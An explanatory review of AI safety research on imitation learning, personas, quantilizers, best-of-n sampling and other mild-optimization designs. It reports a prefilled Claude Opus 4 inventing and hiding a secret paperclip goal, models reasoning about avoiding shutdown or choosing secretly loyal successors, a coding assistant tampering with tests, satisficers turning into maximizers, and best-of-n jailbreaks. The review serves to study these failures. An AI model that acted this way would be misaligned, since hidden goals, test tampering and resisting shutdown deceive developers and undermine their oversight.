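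Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, there is also a limit on how likely the imitator can make it. The imitator can ask the demonstrator for help, and these requests quickly become rare. But the demonstrator must stay available, and the imitator has to keep track of many possible explanations of the demonstrator's behavior. Pretraining a language model normally produces a single network, which doesn't ask a demonstrator for help during training.

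### Playing a character with a goal

An imitator can also act on a goal without a hidden planner, by imitating someone who has that goal. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a pretrained language model to an author. To continue a story in which a man secretly wants the job his former colleague is applying for, the model has to represent what both of them know and want. The same ability lets it continue a story about a machine that will do anything to reach its goal.

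The prompt determines which character the model plays. Suppose a machine with a secret goal narrates one document in 10,000. Half of those documents contain a phrase such as "I must not reveal my secret goal", while only one in a million of the other documents does. After such a phrase, a perfect imitator should expect a machine with a secret goal with probability

0.00005 / (0.00005 + 0.000001) ≈ 0.98

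Marks and colleagues give an example from Claude Opus 4, an assistant that Anthropic had trained well beyond imitation. They asked it what made it different from other assistants, and wrote the opening of its private reasoning themselves, with words about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued by writing that its goal was to make paperclips, reasoned about how to hide this, and then gave an ordinary helpful answer. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Anthropic's later training encouraged this goal. Paperclips are a standard example in stories about AI takeover, so the model was probably filling in a secret goal that an AI character would be likely to have.

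A character's words can also shape what comes next. Dumas recounts anecdotes about stories written by pretrained models in which a character produces a magic book, declares that whatever it contains will influence the rest of the story, and then writes in it. Those words steer the story because they become part of the text the model is continuing. The plot can matter as well. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that treats a conversation as the opening of a novel about a helpful assistant who later becomes corrupt. The assistant has no bad intentions in the early chapters, but the model predicts that the assistant will become corrupt later.

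The writer Gwern Branwen imagined a disastrous version of this, which Cohen and Hutter call the character destiny argument. In it, an imitator concludes that its recent actions belong to the origin story of a superintelligent AI, and it continues the story by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter think this is unlikely unless somebody sets it up deliberately. Even then, the model would write what a human author would write. Human authors can describe a takeover in broad terms but don't know how to carry one out, so their stories contain no plan that would work in the real world.

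This argument is a good answer to the fear of extinction, but smaller harms don't require superhuman plans. Human writers can write a convincing fraudulent email or a script that deletes files. A model playing a character who does these things can do real damage if it has access to an email account or a computer.

Cohen and Hutter conclude that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction, but they don't claim that imitators never satisfy goals literally. A faithful copy still games goals as often as its demonstrators do. Neither Christiano's robot, which dropped its blocks every time, nor the version of GPT-4.1 trained on examples of cheating needed a hidden planner to defeat its designers' purpose. Cohen and Hutter also limit their conclusion to imitation. They consider agents trained to plan over the long term much more dangerous, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't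 do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) reaches a far less reassuring result about reward training that starts from an imitator.

### Evidence from trained models

Direct tests of deception in models trained only to predict text are hard to find, because researchers usually test assistants, which have had further training. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) followed one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through 16 stages of training. They used 76 tasks to test for reasoning about avoiding shutdown, hiding unwanted behavior and similar strategies. The earliest version they tested, which had already learned to imitate example responses, is the closest their study comes to a pure imitator. It showed such reasoning in 25 percent of the tasks. That figure depends heavily on which AI judge does the scoring, since the two judges agreed on only about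 69 percent of responses on average across the stages.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did test models that had only learned to predict text. They told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it thousands of questions, each describing a scenario with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and must choose whether to make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters whose training text differed in its content about AI. The added documents made up about 1 percent of the text and described AI systems in situations like those in the first group of questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

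| Training text | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give 50 percent, so the 45 percent for ordinary text is weak evidence of any settled preference. The differences between the models are more informative, and suggest that each model was predicting what an AI character would do, based on how its training text portrayed AI. If training on human text reliably produced a planner with the goal of gaining power, 1 percent of extra documents should not have reduced the misaligned choices to 9 percent. But a deceptive planner might also give the well-behaved answer, and multiple-choice questions can't rule that out.

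Marks and colleagues looked for signs of a preference outside the assistant's replies. They wrote a user's message that offered two tasks, one harmless and one harmful, and said a coin flip would decide between them. The model had to continue the message from just before the result. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with the result that led to the harmless task 88 percent of the time, and with the other result 1 percent of the time. The pretrained model it was built from typically gave each result a probability of about 50 percent, so the preference appeared only after further training. However, the tasks were chosen to match the finished assistant's likes and dislikes, so the test might not have revealed different aims in the pretrained model.

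There is better evidence that predictors learn to plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that some language models in the Qwen-3 family represent a word such as "accountant" before writing it, and that this makes them write "an" instead of "a". The ability increased with model size up to 14 billion parameters, the largest size they studied. When completing rhyming couplets, however, even the large models seldom planned far ahead. Planning what to write, as any good author does, doesn't imply having a goal in the outside world.

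*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) came closest to finding the planner that Krueger described. The researchers trained networks to predict the actions of agents that had to visit colored locations in a particular order, moving on a simple grid or controlling a simulated four-legged robot. The training records contained no rewards or labels for the agents' goals. On the grid, the researchers could still tell from the network's internal activity which location an agent was heading for, with growing confidence as the agent moved.

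Kobayashi and colleagues then trained a small add-on for each location that made a simple linear change to the activity in the middle of the network. With one switched on, the network stopped predicting what an unknown agent would do and headed for that location. By switching the add-ons on in the right order, the researchers got it to complete longer routes than any in its training, with locations in new combinations. The network had shown no goal of its own, but it had learned how to pursue the goals of all the agents it copied, and a small change to its internal activity was enough to select one.

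## What do quantilizers guarantee?

Searching an imitator's outputs for the highest score can turn a rare human fault into normal behavior. A quantilizer limits that search by picking at random from the top fraction q of the base policy's actions, ranked by proxy reward. The value of q limits how much more likely any action can become than it was under the base policy. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the design in 2015.

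### Between copying and maximizing

A quantilizer chooses an action in three steps:

1. It ranks the base policy's possible actions by proxy reward.
2. Starting from the top, it keeps actions until their base probabilities add up to q.
3. It picks one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

If q is 1, a quantilizer keeps every action and imitates the base policy. As q approaches 0, it keeps only the action with the highest proxy reward and becomes a maximizer, although it still never takes an action that the base policy would never take. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, calls a quantilizer based on human behavior a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

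Suppose a coding assistant has to fix the leap-year bug, and its proxy reward is the share of the project's tests that pass. The table shows four actions the assistant could take, what each is worth to the developer, and how often quantilizers with different values of q would choose it.

| Action | Tests passed | Value to developer | q = 1 (imitation) | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
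| Changes the tests | 100% | −5 | 1% | 2% | 10% | 100% |
| Corrects the rule and checks similar code | 98% | 1 | 9% | 18% | 90% | 0% |
| Corrects the rule only | 95% | 0.8 | 60% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Submits a patch that doesn't work | 90% | 0 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average value** | | | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.40 | −5 |

When q is 0.5, the two actions ranked above the plain correction take up 10 of the top 50 percentage points. That leaves room for 40 of the plain correction's 60 points, so the quantilizer chooses it with a probability of 40/50, or 80 percent.

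With q = 0.5, the assistant is more useful than the people it copies, because it never submits a broken patch and still rarely tampers with the tests. With q = 0.1, it is less useful than they are, and with q = 0.01 it always tampers. A developer who watched only the proxy reward would see it rise from 94 to 100 percent as q fell, and would see no sign of the tampering.

### How much likelier a disaster can become

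Let B(a) be the base policy's probability of taking action a, and Q(a) the quantilizer's. An action that fits completely into the top fraction has Q(a) = B(a) / q. If an action only partly fits, only part of its base probability counts, so Q(a) is lower than that. The remaining actions have a probability of zero. For every action, therefore,

Q(a) ≤ B(a) / q

Suppose a disaster has a probability of one in a million under the base policy and earns the highest proxy reward. A maximizer would cause it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cause it with probability 0.000001 / 0.01, or one in 10,000. A lower proxy reward could reduce that probability but never increase it.

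The same limit applies to harm in general. Give each action a cost c(a) for any harm that the proxy reward leaves out. The cost can be as large as you like, but not negative. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (expected cost of the base policy) / q

A quantilizer that picks from the top 10 percent of actions has at most 10 times the base policy's expected cost, and one that picks from the top 1 percent has at most 100 times. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful or how harmful they are. MIRI gives the example of a machine told to cure cancer, which could lower cancer rates by making another fatal illness more common. Its designers may never have thought of this, but if people almost never do such things, a quantilizer is unlikely to either.

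### Why no other method does better

Taylor also proved that no other method earns more proxy reward under the same guarantee. Suppose a method takes some action more than 1/q times as often as the base policy does. If all the harm came from that action, the method's expected harm would exceed the limit. A method that must stay within the limit wherever the harm lies therefore can't give any action a probability above B(a) / q. A quantilizer earns the most proxy reward possible under that rule because it starts with the highest-scoring action and works down, giving each action as much probability as the rule allows until the probabilities add up to 1.

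A commenter on the online post *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem the important part of Taylor's work, because many other methods also keep a system close to a safe policy. The theorem applies when designers have a policy they know is safe and know nothing about the hidden costs except that they are never negative. Designers who know more can do better. For example, if they know the danger is tampering with tests, they can make the tests read-only.

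The best value of q depends on how much harm the proxy reward leaves out. Let k be the average amount of this harm under the base policy. The quantilizer's average true reward is then at least its average proxy reward minus k / q. Suppose k is 0.005 and the base policy's proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the top fraction q averages 1 − q/2.

| q | Average proxy reward | Largest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed true reward |
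|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 5 | −4.0 |

Here q = 0.1 gives the best guarantee, and q = 0.01 gives the same guarantee as plain imitation. But the designers must estimate k without seeing the hidden costs. If k were really 0.5, the guarantee at q = 0.1 would fall to about −4, and imitation would be the best choice.

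### When the guarantee fails

Taylor's result assumes that the proxy reward may leave out harms but not benefits. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) drops that assumption and splits the true reward into the proxy reward and a hidden part, which can be positive or negative. Carey assumes that the demonstrators' actions lose at most k on average through the hidden part, because a good teacher may forget to state a requirement but should still follow it when demonstrating. The method with the best guarantee then depends on how good or bad the hidden part can be.

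| Hidden part of the true reward | Method with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never above zero, but can be arbitrarily bad | Quantilizing | Average proxy reward of the top fraction q, minus k / q |
| Never below −c, but can be arbitrarily good | Maximizing or imitating, whichever guarantees more | Highest proxy reward minus c, or the demonstrators' average proxy reward minus k |
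| No limit in either direction | Imitating | The demonstrators' average proxy reward minus k |

Hidden benefits cause trouble because a quantilizer may discard them while multiplying the harms. Suppose 1 percent of programmers' edits remove a safety check, which does 1,000 points of hidden harm, and another 1 percent add one, which does 1,000 points of hidden good. For an imitator, these cancel out on average. Now suppose that removing checks makes the code faster and raises the proxy reward, while adding them lowers it. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 removes a check in 10 percent of its edits and never adds one, so it loses an average of 100 points per edit. The loss grows with the stakes and has no upper limit.

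A quantilizer with q between 0 and 1 has no advantage if the hidden part can be good without limit but no worse than −c. A maximizer can then lose at most c, and an imitator at most k on average. Carey shows that any other strategy does no better in the worst case than a mixture of the two, so its guarantee can't exceed the higher of theirs. For example, if demonstrators average 5 and k is 1, imitating them guarantees 4. If the highest proxy reward is 10, maximizing guarantees 7 when c is 3, but only 2 when c is 8.

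In *When to use quantilization*, a post from the same year, Carey considers which assumption is realistic. Because actions by people or AI systems can have enormous consequences, both good and bad, Carey thinks the hidden part has no limit in either direction for a machine that works on its own at all kinds of tasks, so only imitation has a guarantee. Quantilizing could still suit a narrower task if it is enough to do slightly better than a person, if people have put everything important into either the proxy reward or the demonstrations, and if the machine won't make large hidden benefits rarer. The proxy reward must also rise enough to justify departing from imitation. Carey wrote that it was still unclear whether any important task meets these conditions.

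### Three games and a grid

Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks, each an existing game with a reward that could mislead the learner.

| Task | True reward | Proxy reward | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Reaching the finish quickly | How far to the right the car is | Stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish |
| Hopper | Staying up and moving forward | How far the robot leans forward at the ankle | Leaned forward and fell over |
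| Video Pinball | Score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely |

Carey built each quantilizer by ranking recordings of human play by proxy reward, then using behavior cloning on the top fraction. The three maximizers learned by reinforcement learning instead, and all of them gamed the proxy. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizers on every task.

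The quantilizers had more trouble beating imitation than beating the maximizers. In Hopper, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than a clone trained on all the recordings, but quantilizers with larger q hardly improved on the clone. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilizing "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is true of the maximizers but not of imitation.

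The results differ from what the theory predicts. The guarantee applies only to Video Pinball, because it is the only task where the hidden part of the reward can never be positive. Hopper has no guarantee, but people whose robots leaned further forward also tended to walk better, so selecting for lean also selected for good walking. Within the range of human play, a higher proxy reward evidently went with better walking, even though maximizing it made the robot fall over.

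The values of q are also unclear. In describing the methods, Carey gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5, but the results figure lists 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, and the only clear success was at 0.01. The top 1 percent is about 38 of the 3,835 Hopper recordings, 9 of the 901 for Mountain Car and 4 of the 380 for Video Pinball. A network can't learn much about pinball from four games, so part of the disappointing result may come from a lack of data rather than a flaw in quantilizing.

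*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a simpler test on a small grid. One square reported a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, while up to four good squares were worth 0.9 each. An ordinary reinforcement learner spent nearly all its time on the bad square, and its average true reward was never above 0.03. A quantilizing agent explored the grid, picked a square at random from those with high reported rewards, and stayed there. With four good squares, it averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on its threshold. This is close to the 0.72 expected from picking one of the five high-scoring squares at random. With only one good square, it averaged between 0.05 and 0.38, so quantilizing works best when good solutions far outnumber bad ones.

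Everitt and colleagues think quantilizers would help in CoastRunners, though they did not test this. By giving up about 20 percent of the score from circling the lagoon, a quantilizer could probably choose from a wide range of ways to win the race.

### Drawing many outputs and keeping the best

*Quantilization*, a summary on the online forum LessWrong, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But developers of language models use a closely related method called best-of-n sampling. They draw n outputs from the base policy, score each one with a proxy reward, and keep the highest-scoring one.

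Like a quantilizer with q = 1/n, best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as it was under the base distribution. An output can win only if it appears among the n draws, and an output with base probability p appears with probability at most n × p. For example, if a disaster has a base probability of one in a million and earns the top score, best-of-100 will select it with probability just under one in 10,000.

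The two methods differ when a bad output is more common. In the earlier example, the imitator changes the test once in 100 attempts, and best-of-100 changes it 63 percent of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 changes it every time, provided that changing the test scores highest.

Researchers usually describe the distance between best-of-n and the base policy with the formula

KL(best-of-n ‖ base) = ln n − (n − 1) / n

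*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is only an upper limit on the KL divergence. It is nearly exact when n is not too large and every output is very improbable, as with long pieces of text. But if the base policy has two equally likely outputs, the KL divergence cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.62 nats for n = 100 and keeps growing with n.

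Beirami and colleagues also analyze a method that keeps drawing outputs until one reaches a set score. If a fraction q of outputs reach that score, the method is a quantilizer. It needs 1/q draws on average and has a KL divergence of ln(1/q). The next table compares best-of-100 with two quantilizers when every output is very improbable. The win rate is how often the selected output scores higher than an ordinary output from the base policy.

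| | Best-of-100 | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Quantilizer, q = 0.027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most any output's probability can grow | 100-fold | 100-fold | 37-fold |
| KL divergence | 3.62 nats | 4.61 nats | 3.62 nats |
| Win rate | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.7% |

Best-of-100 has a higher win rate than the quantilizer at the same KL divergence, so Beirami and colleagues prefer it. But the quantilizer wins more often if both methods have the same limit on how much likelier an output can become. This follows from Taylor's theorem. The limit matters more for rare disasters, because the KL divergence is an average and can stay small even if the probability of one rare output grows greatly. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) connects the KL divergence and the limit through a family of measures called Rényi divergences. For best-of-n, the formula at one end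 of the family is the KL formula above, and at the other end it approaches ln n, the logarithm of the largest factor by which an output's probability can grow.

A large n can still be unsafe. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) points out that a proxy reward may be accurate only for typical outputs, and that the selected output becomes less typical as n grows. Beirami and colleagues mention that other researchers have used best-of-n to jailbreak language models, that is, to get them to break their safety rules. An attacker needs only one success, and a model that usually refuses a dangerous request may comply in one of many attempts.

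### Who supplies a safe base policy?

A quantilizer's guarantee is relative to its base policy, so it offers little protection if the base policy is dangerous. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) suggests using a language model trained on human text as the base policy and asking it to continue as a good person working on the task. But the model might continue as someone who only thinks they are good, and Jermyn sees no reliable way to rule this out.

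Small flaws in a copy also become larger. As before, let d be the largest gap between the person's and the imitator's probabilities for any set of actions. If the imitator serves as the base policy, then

P(quantilizer acts catastrophically) ≤ (P(person acts catastrophically) + d) / q

With the earlier figures of one in a million for the person and 0.001 for d, setting q to 0.01 raises the limit from about 0.1 percent to about 10 percent. AI-written training text creates a similar problem. The earlier imitator that learned partly from cheating AI agents tampered with tests about 11 percent of the time. If tampering scores highest, quantilizing that imitator at q = 0.1 makes it tamper every time.

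The base policy also has to reflect how often people do something, not how many ways there are to do it. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* worries that a superintelligent machine could list thousands of near-identical versions of one dangerous action, so that they fill the top 10 percent. Another commenter replies that the machine samples from a learned model of what trusted people do, not from a list it writes itself, so a dangerous action that people rarely take stays rare however many versions of it exist.

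A very accurate model of one person has the opposite problem. If it assigns nearly all its probability to one action, the top 10 percent of its predictions contains the same action as the other 90 percent, and quantilizing changes nothing. A possible remedy is to vary the circumstances slightly, for example by asking what the person would do if they saw the options in a different order or had just thought of a random word. This would widen the range of plausible actions, but some changes could make the decisions worse. The remedy is less necessary for a model trained on many different people.

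### Does safety disappear as power grows?

Jermyn's main objection is that whatever makes a quantilizer more powerful also makes it more dangerous. With q near 1, it is about as safe as a person and hardly more capable. A smaller q lets it produce unusual outputs, which include the best idea a great biologist might ever have, but also the outputs of a deceptive AI pretending to be a great biologist.

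A quantilizer would need a q of about 1/10,000 to reliably pick a move as rare among people as AlphaGo's move 37, and this could raise the chance of a one-in-a-million disaster to 1 percent. In general, if the base policy succeeds at a task with probability s and causes a disaster with probability p, a quantilizer that reliably succeeds will cause a disaster with probability at most about p / s. The guarantee is therefore useful only for tasks where success, even if rare, is far more common than disaster.

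The search also requires a lot of compute, because finding an output in the top one-millionth takes about a million draws. Jermyn suspects that developers would get more from a bigger model or longer training.

A commenter on Jermyn's post replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that maximize a goal, not safer than the base policy. The commenter expected the loss of safety from filtering to be fairly unimportant, as long as the training data are safe and the task doesn't need a very small q. They also suggested training a second model on the selected outputs. That model could produce similar outputs with less computation because it wouldn't repeat the search, but it would be another imperfect copy.

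An online critic went further in 2021 and argued that a quantilizer is practically equivalent to a perfect maximizer restricted to short plans. In a long, random list of strategies, it takes about 1/q entries on average to reach one in the top fraction q. That strategy's position in the list can be written in about log₂(1/q) bits, or roughly 7 bits for q = 0.01. A maximizer that can output that many bits, plus a fixed number to describe the list, can specify that strategy or a better one. Conversely, if short strategies are common in the base distribution, a quantilizer will do about as well as the best short strategy. Researchers at MIRI had already considered restricting a machine's output and found it unsatisfactory, so the critic judged quantilizers a failure too.

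This argument mostly compares how well the two systems achieve the stated goal, rather than how they achieve it. It also depends on a base distribution that favors strategies with short descriptions. There, "go to a computer and run this program" may be a common strategy even if the program is a dangerous maximizer. People very rarely start dangerous maximizers, however few bits it takes to describe doing so. MIRI similarly argues that a machine that accepts any good enough plan might build a maximizer to do the job, whereas a quantilizer will probably avoid this if it would be bizarre under its base policy. The critic's comparison is therefore a good reason not to use random programs as a base policy, but it doesn't refute the guarantee for a base policy that copies people.

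### Many choices in a row

A more serious difficulty is that the guarantee weakens over long tasks if the machine quantilizes each step separately. Suppose it makes ten choices and quantilizes each at q = 0.1. Each choice can become up to 10 times as likely as under the base policy, so a sequence of ten can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. A disaster that requires all ten steps and happens once in 10 billion attempts under the base policy could become certain. If the machine instead treats the ten-step plan as a single action and quantilizes it once at q = 0.1, no sequence becomes more than 10 times as likely.

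Spreading one limit over all the steps is safer but gives up much of the benefit. A tenfold limit spread evenly over ten steps lets each step become only about 1.26 times likelier. Applying a limit separately at each step is much worse for long outputs. If a language model quantilized every token at q = 0.5, a passage of 1,000 tokens could become 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times likelier. Best-of-n avoids this within a single response because it scores complete responses, but an agent that uses it at each of a hundred steps has the same problem.

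Quantilizing each choice separately is acceptable if the harms add up. If each edit to a program can do its own damage and the edits don't interact, total expected damage rises at most 1/q-fold, however many edits there are. Taylor described a case where this assumption fails. A trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and its base policy decides by tossing a coin. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the resulting file as a program. Trades that encoded a dangerous AI would cause a catastrophe, yet no single trade would be more than twice as likely as under the base policy. Taylor did not expect independent quantilizing to produce such a sequence, but the example shows that checking each action separately can miss a danger that comes from their combination.

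Picking at random from the best complete plans can also fail when many of them exploit the same error. Everitt and colleagues imagine a single state whose reported reward is far too high, with many different routes leading to it. Most high-scoring plans then go through that state, so a plan picked at random from them probably will too. Their solution is to ensure that the available plans get their rewards from different states. They describe a general method for this but consider it impractical because it requires estimating the value of every possible fixed policy.

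Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilizers to sequential decisions in 2018 with a method that computers can carry out efficiently. Kosoy's setting is a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and the chance of reaching each next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent knows these chances and the proxy reward in each state. Each state also has an unknown hidden penalty, which costs the base policy an average of at most η (the Greek letter eta) per step. The agent looks for the policy with the best worst-case result, which turns out to be the one that maximizes

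average proxy reward − η × R

R is the largest ratio, across all states, of the share of time the new policy spends in a state to the share the base policy spends there. These shares give near-term steps more weight than distant ones. If the new policy spends 10 percent of its time in a state where the base policy spends 1 percent, R is at least 10. In the worst case, all the hidden harm is in the state with the largest ratio, just as Taylor's proof puts all the harm on one action.

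For example, suppose the base policy spends 1 percent of its time in states where someone has tampered with the tests. Each step in these states earns 1 point of proxy reward, and each step elsewhere earns 0.8. Each extra percentage point of time there adds 0.002 to the average proxy reward and raises R by 1. If η is more than 0.002, the agent gains nothing by spending more time there than people do.

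Kosoy proved that when later rewards shrink by a constant factor per step, some best quantilizing policy depends only on the current state, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Unlike an ordinary best policy, it may need to choose actions at random. The time to compute it grows only as a power of the problem's size, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than maximizing.

This approach limits how often the agent visits each state, but doesn't directly limit how likely any sequence of actions becomes. It therefore works only if each state's description includes everything that determines the harm. In Taylor's trading example, the state would have to include the contents of the file, and a million trades can produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different files. An agent working with real software or on the internet also doesn't know all the possible states or the chances of moving between them, and would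 have to learn them while it acts.

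## What other forms of mild optimization are there?

Quantilizers depend on people to supply a safe base policy. Other designs try to limit the search for high scores in different ways, some without any human behavior to copy. Taylor et al. (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call the general problem mild optimization. They want systems that "try as hard as necessary but no harder", achieving their goals pretty well, with pretty high probability, using plans that are clever but not as clever as possible. The online wiki entry *Mild optimization* gives the example of a machine tasked with painting one car pink. It should paint the car and stop, without working to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score.

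Many AI systems in 2016 were mild only because they were weak. Programmers made others mild by hand, for example by limiting how far ahead chess programs searched so that people could enjoy playing against them. A general rule is harder to find because, as Taylor et al. note, it isn't clear how to measure how hard a system is optimizing.

### Accepting any plan that is good enough

Bostrom suggested satisficing as an alternative to maximizing. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected result is above a threshold. If a factory's owner wants at least a 99.9 percent chance of making at least 1,234,567 paperclips, an ordinary production run would meet the threshold, but so might a plan to make as many paperclips as physically possible. Bostrom acknowledges the flaw, which is that the rule gives the machine no reason to avoid the extreme plan, and that plan may be the first one it considers.

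A satisficer's safety therefore depends on where its plans come from. If it draws them at random from an imitator and takes the first one above the threshold, it is a quantilizer and has the same guarantee. It gets no protection from human behavior if its plans come from another source.

Armstrong (2011) notes in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a satisficer can also reach its threshold by turning itself into a maximizer. A maximizer's expected result is at least as good as a satisficer's, so if the satisficer has any acceptable plan, becoming a maximizer should be acceptable too. This may also be the easiest option for a machine that can rewrite its own code.

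A commenter on Armstrong's post gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its goal only by becoming a maximizer. Sally wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips from a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or hold out for 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected prize before the toss is 8.5. If she becomes a maximizer before the toss, she will hold out for 10, which raises her expected prize to 9.

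Other commenters correctly objected that a satisficer already meeting its threshold has no reason to change, but it also has no reason to stay as it is. The wiki entry makes the same point about smaller steps, since at many stages of planning, taking the top-ranked option is as easy as taking a random good one.

### Capping the goal

Designers can also limit the goal itself. A capped goal gives full marks for 1,000 paperclips and nothing extra for more. The machine still maximizes its expected score, which is now the probability of reaching the cap.

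An agent with a capped goal would reject some gambles that a satisficer would accept. Suppose the target is 9 paperclips, and a plan has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of producing 10¹⁰¹ of them. Its expected output is 10, so a satisficer would accept it. Under a goal capped at 9, the plan is almost worthless because it nearly always produces nothing.

Capped goals don't rely on human behavior at all, but a machine with a capped goal can always try to make success more certain. Suppose it is asked for one pink car, and each car it paints has an independent chance of one in 1,000 of not counting as pink, perhaps because of a faulty sensor. One car then gives a 99.9 percent chance that at least one is pink, two cars give 99.9999 percent, and three give 99.9999999 percent. Every extra car raises the chance of success, so the machine keeps painting cars for as long as it can find materials. Asking for exactly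 one car doesn't solve the problem, because the machine could still put unlimited effort into checking its count.

### Aiming at a target range

A target with limits on both sides gives a machine less reason to overshoot. The online post *Agents that don't become maximisers* describes agents that maximize a function of their expected score instead of the score itself. If that function peaks at 9 paperclips, becoming a paperclip maximizer would be a very bad choice for the agent.

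SatisfIA, a research project started by Jobst Heitzig and a colleague, builds agents around such targets, which it calls aspirations. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* describes the simplest version, in which the agent makes the expected value of some quantity equal a given number. Later versions accept a range. The agent works out which expected totals it could still reach after each action. It then picks an action that looks safe and, if that action would miss the target, randomizes between it and one that would miss in the other direction.

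Suppose the target is 100 paperclips, the safe-looking action leads to 90, and another action leads to 130. The agent takes the second action with probability p, where

90 × (1 − p) + 130 × p = 100

so p is 0.25. After each step it adjusts its target in light of what has happened.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. For example, the instruction might be to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The paper proves that the agent will meet any target within reach. The proof assumes that the agent knows the probability of every result of every action and can never return to an earlier situation.

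Because the target is an expected total, an agent could meet it literally with a reckless gamble. A one-in-a-million chance of making 100 million paperclips, and otherwise none, also has an expected total of 100. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that make the total less variable. They also propose separate safety criteria, because the total doesn't measure side effects. One is to avoid situations from which the agent could throw its surroundings into disorder. Another is to stay close to a default policy, which could be learned by observing people, so human behavior is an optional addition to this design. They advise against maximizing the safety criteria too, and suggest that the agent choose at random, with safer actions more likely.

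The method in SatisfIA's *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* (2024) would be hard to apply to today's language models because it requires programmers to write the decision rule by hand and keep it separate from what the machine learns. This rules out using a single large neural network for both. The method also doesn't yet prevent an agent that never maximizes anything from causing another system to do so.

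### Allowing for error in the proxy

A quantilizer's designers have to choose q without knowing how much harm the proxy reward leaves out. Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, proposes basing the choice on how well the proxy performs in tests. People demonstrate a task, both well and badly, and rate the results. A model learns to predict the ratings and how uncertain each prediction is. The designers test the model on held-out rated examples to get an upper limit on its average error for ordinary human behavior. Selecting plans by their predicted value can multiply that error by at most 1/q. The agent chooses among plans at random, with the probabilities that give the best guaranteed result if the error is as large as this limit allows.

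The result is often a quantilizer. Sometimes it also excludes the highest-scoring plans because their estimates are too uncertain. A more accurate proxy lets the agent optimize harder, but provable bounds on error can be far too loose. Gillen cites a bound for a handwritten-digit classifier that guarantees an error rate below about 16 percent, when the true rate is closer to 1.8 percent.

Gillen wants an assistant that could run an experiment or solve a math problem without a complete account of human values. Its safety depends on human behavior because the tests measure the proxy's error only on plans like those people make. The assistant could still satisfy its goal literally by building a successor that maximizes the proxy. Gillen's best guess for preventing this is to penalize plans that gain much more power than expected. A commenter worried that developers will always be tempted to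 let the agent optimize a little more.

An agent with correct beliefs about how its proxy might be wrong doesn't need to be mild. *AISC team report*, a 2023 follow-up by a group studying soft optimization, shows that such an agent can maximize the expected true value, which already involves discounting suspiciously high proxy scores.

For example, suppose one plan in 100,000 is truly worth 10 points, while one in 1,000 is worthless but scores 10 because of a measurement fault. The expected value of a plan that scores 10 is

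10 × 0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.001) ≈ 0.1

so the agent prefers a plan that is reliably worth 3. If it wrongly believes that the fault affects only one plan in 10 million, the same calculation gives 9.9, and it takes the plan that scores 10. The report reaches the same conclusion from its own examples: correct beliefs defeat Goodhart's law, and mistaken ones bring it back.

### Assuming the worst about the reward

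An agent that maximizes reward can also be cautious, like Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator. Such a pessimistic agent uses a low estimate of the reward wherever there is little evidence.

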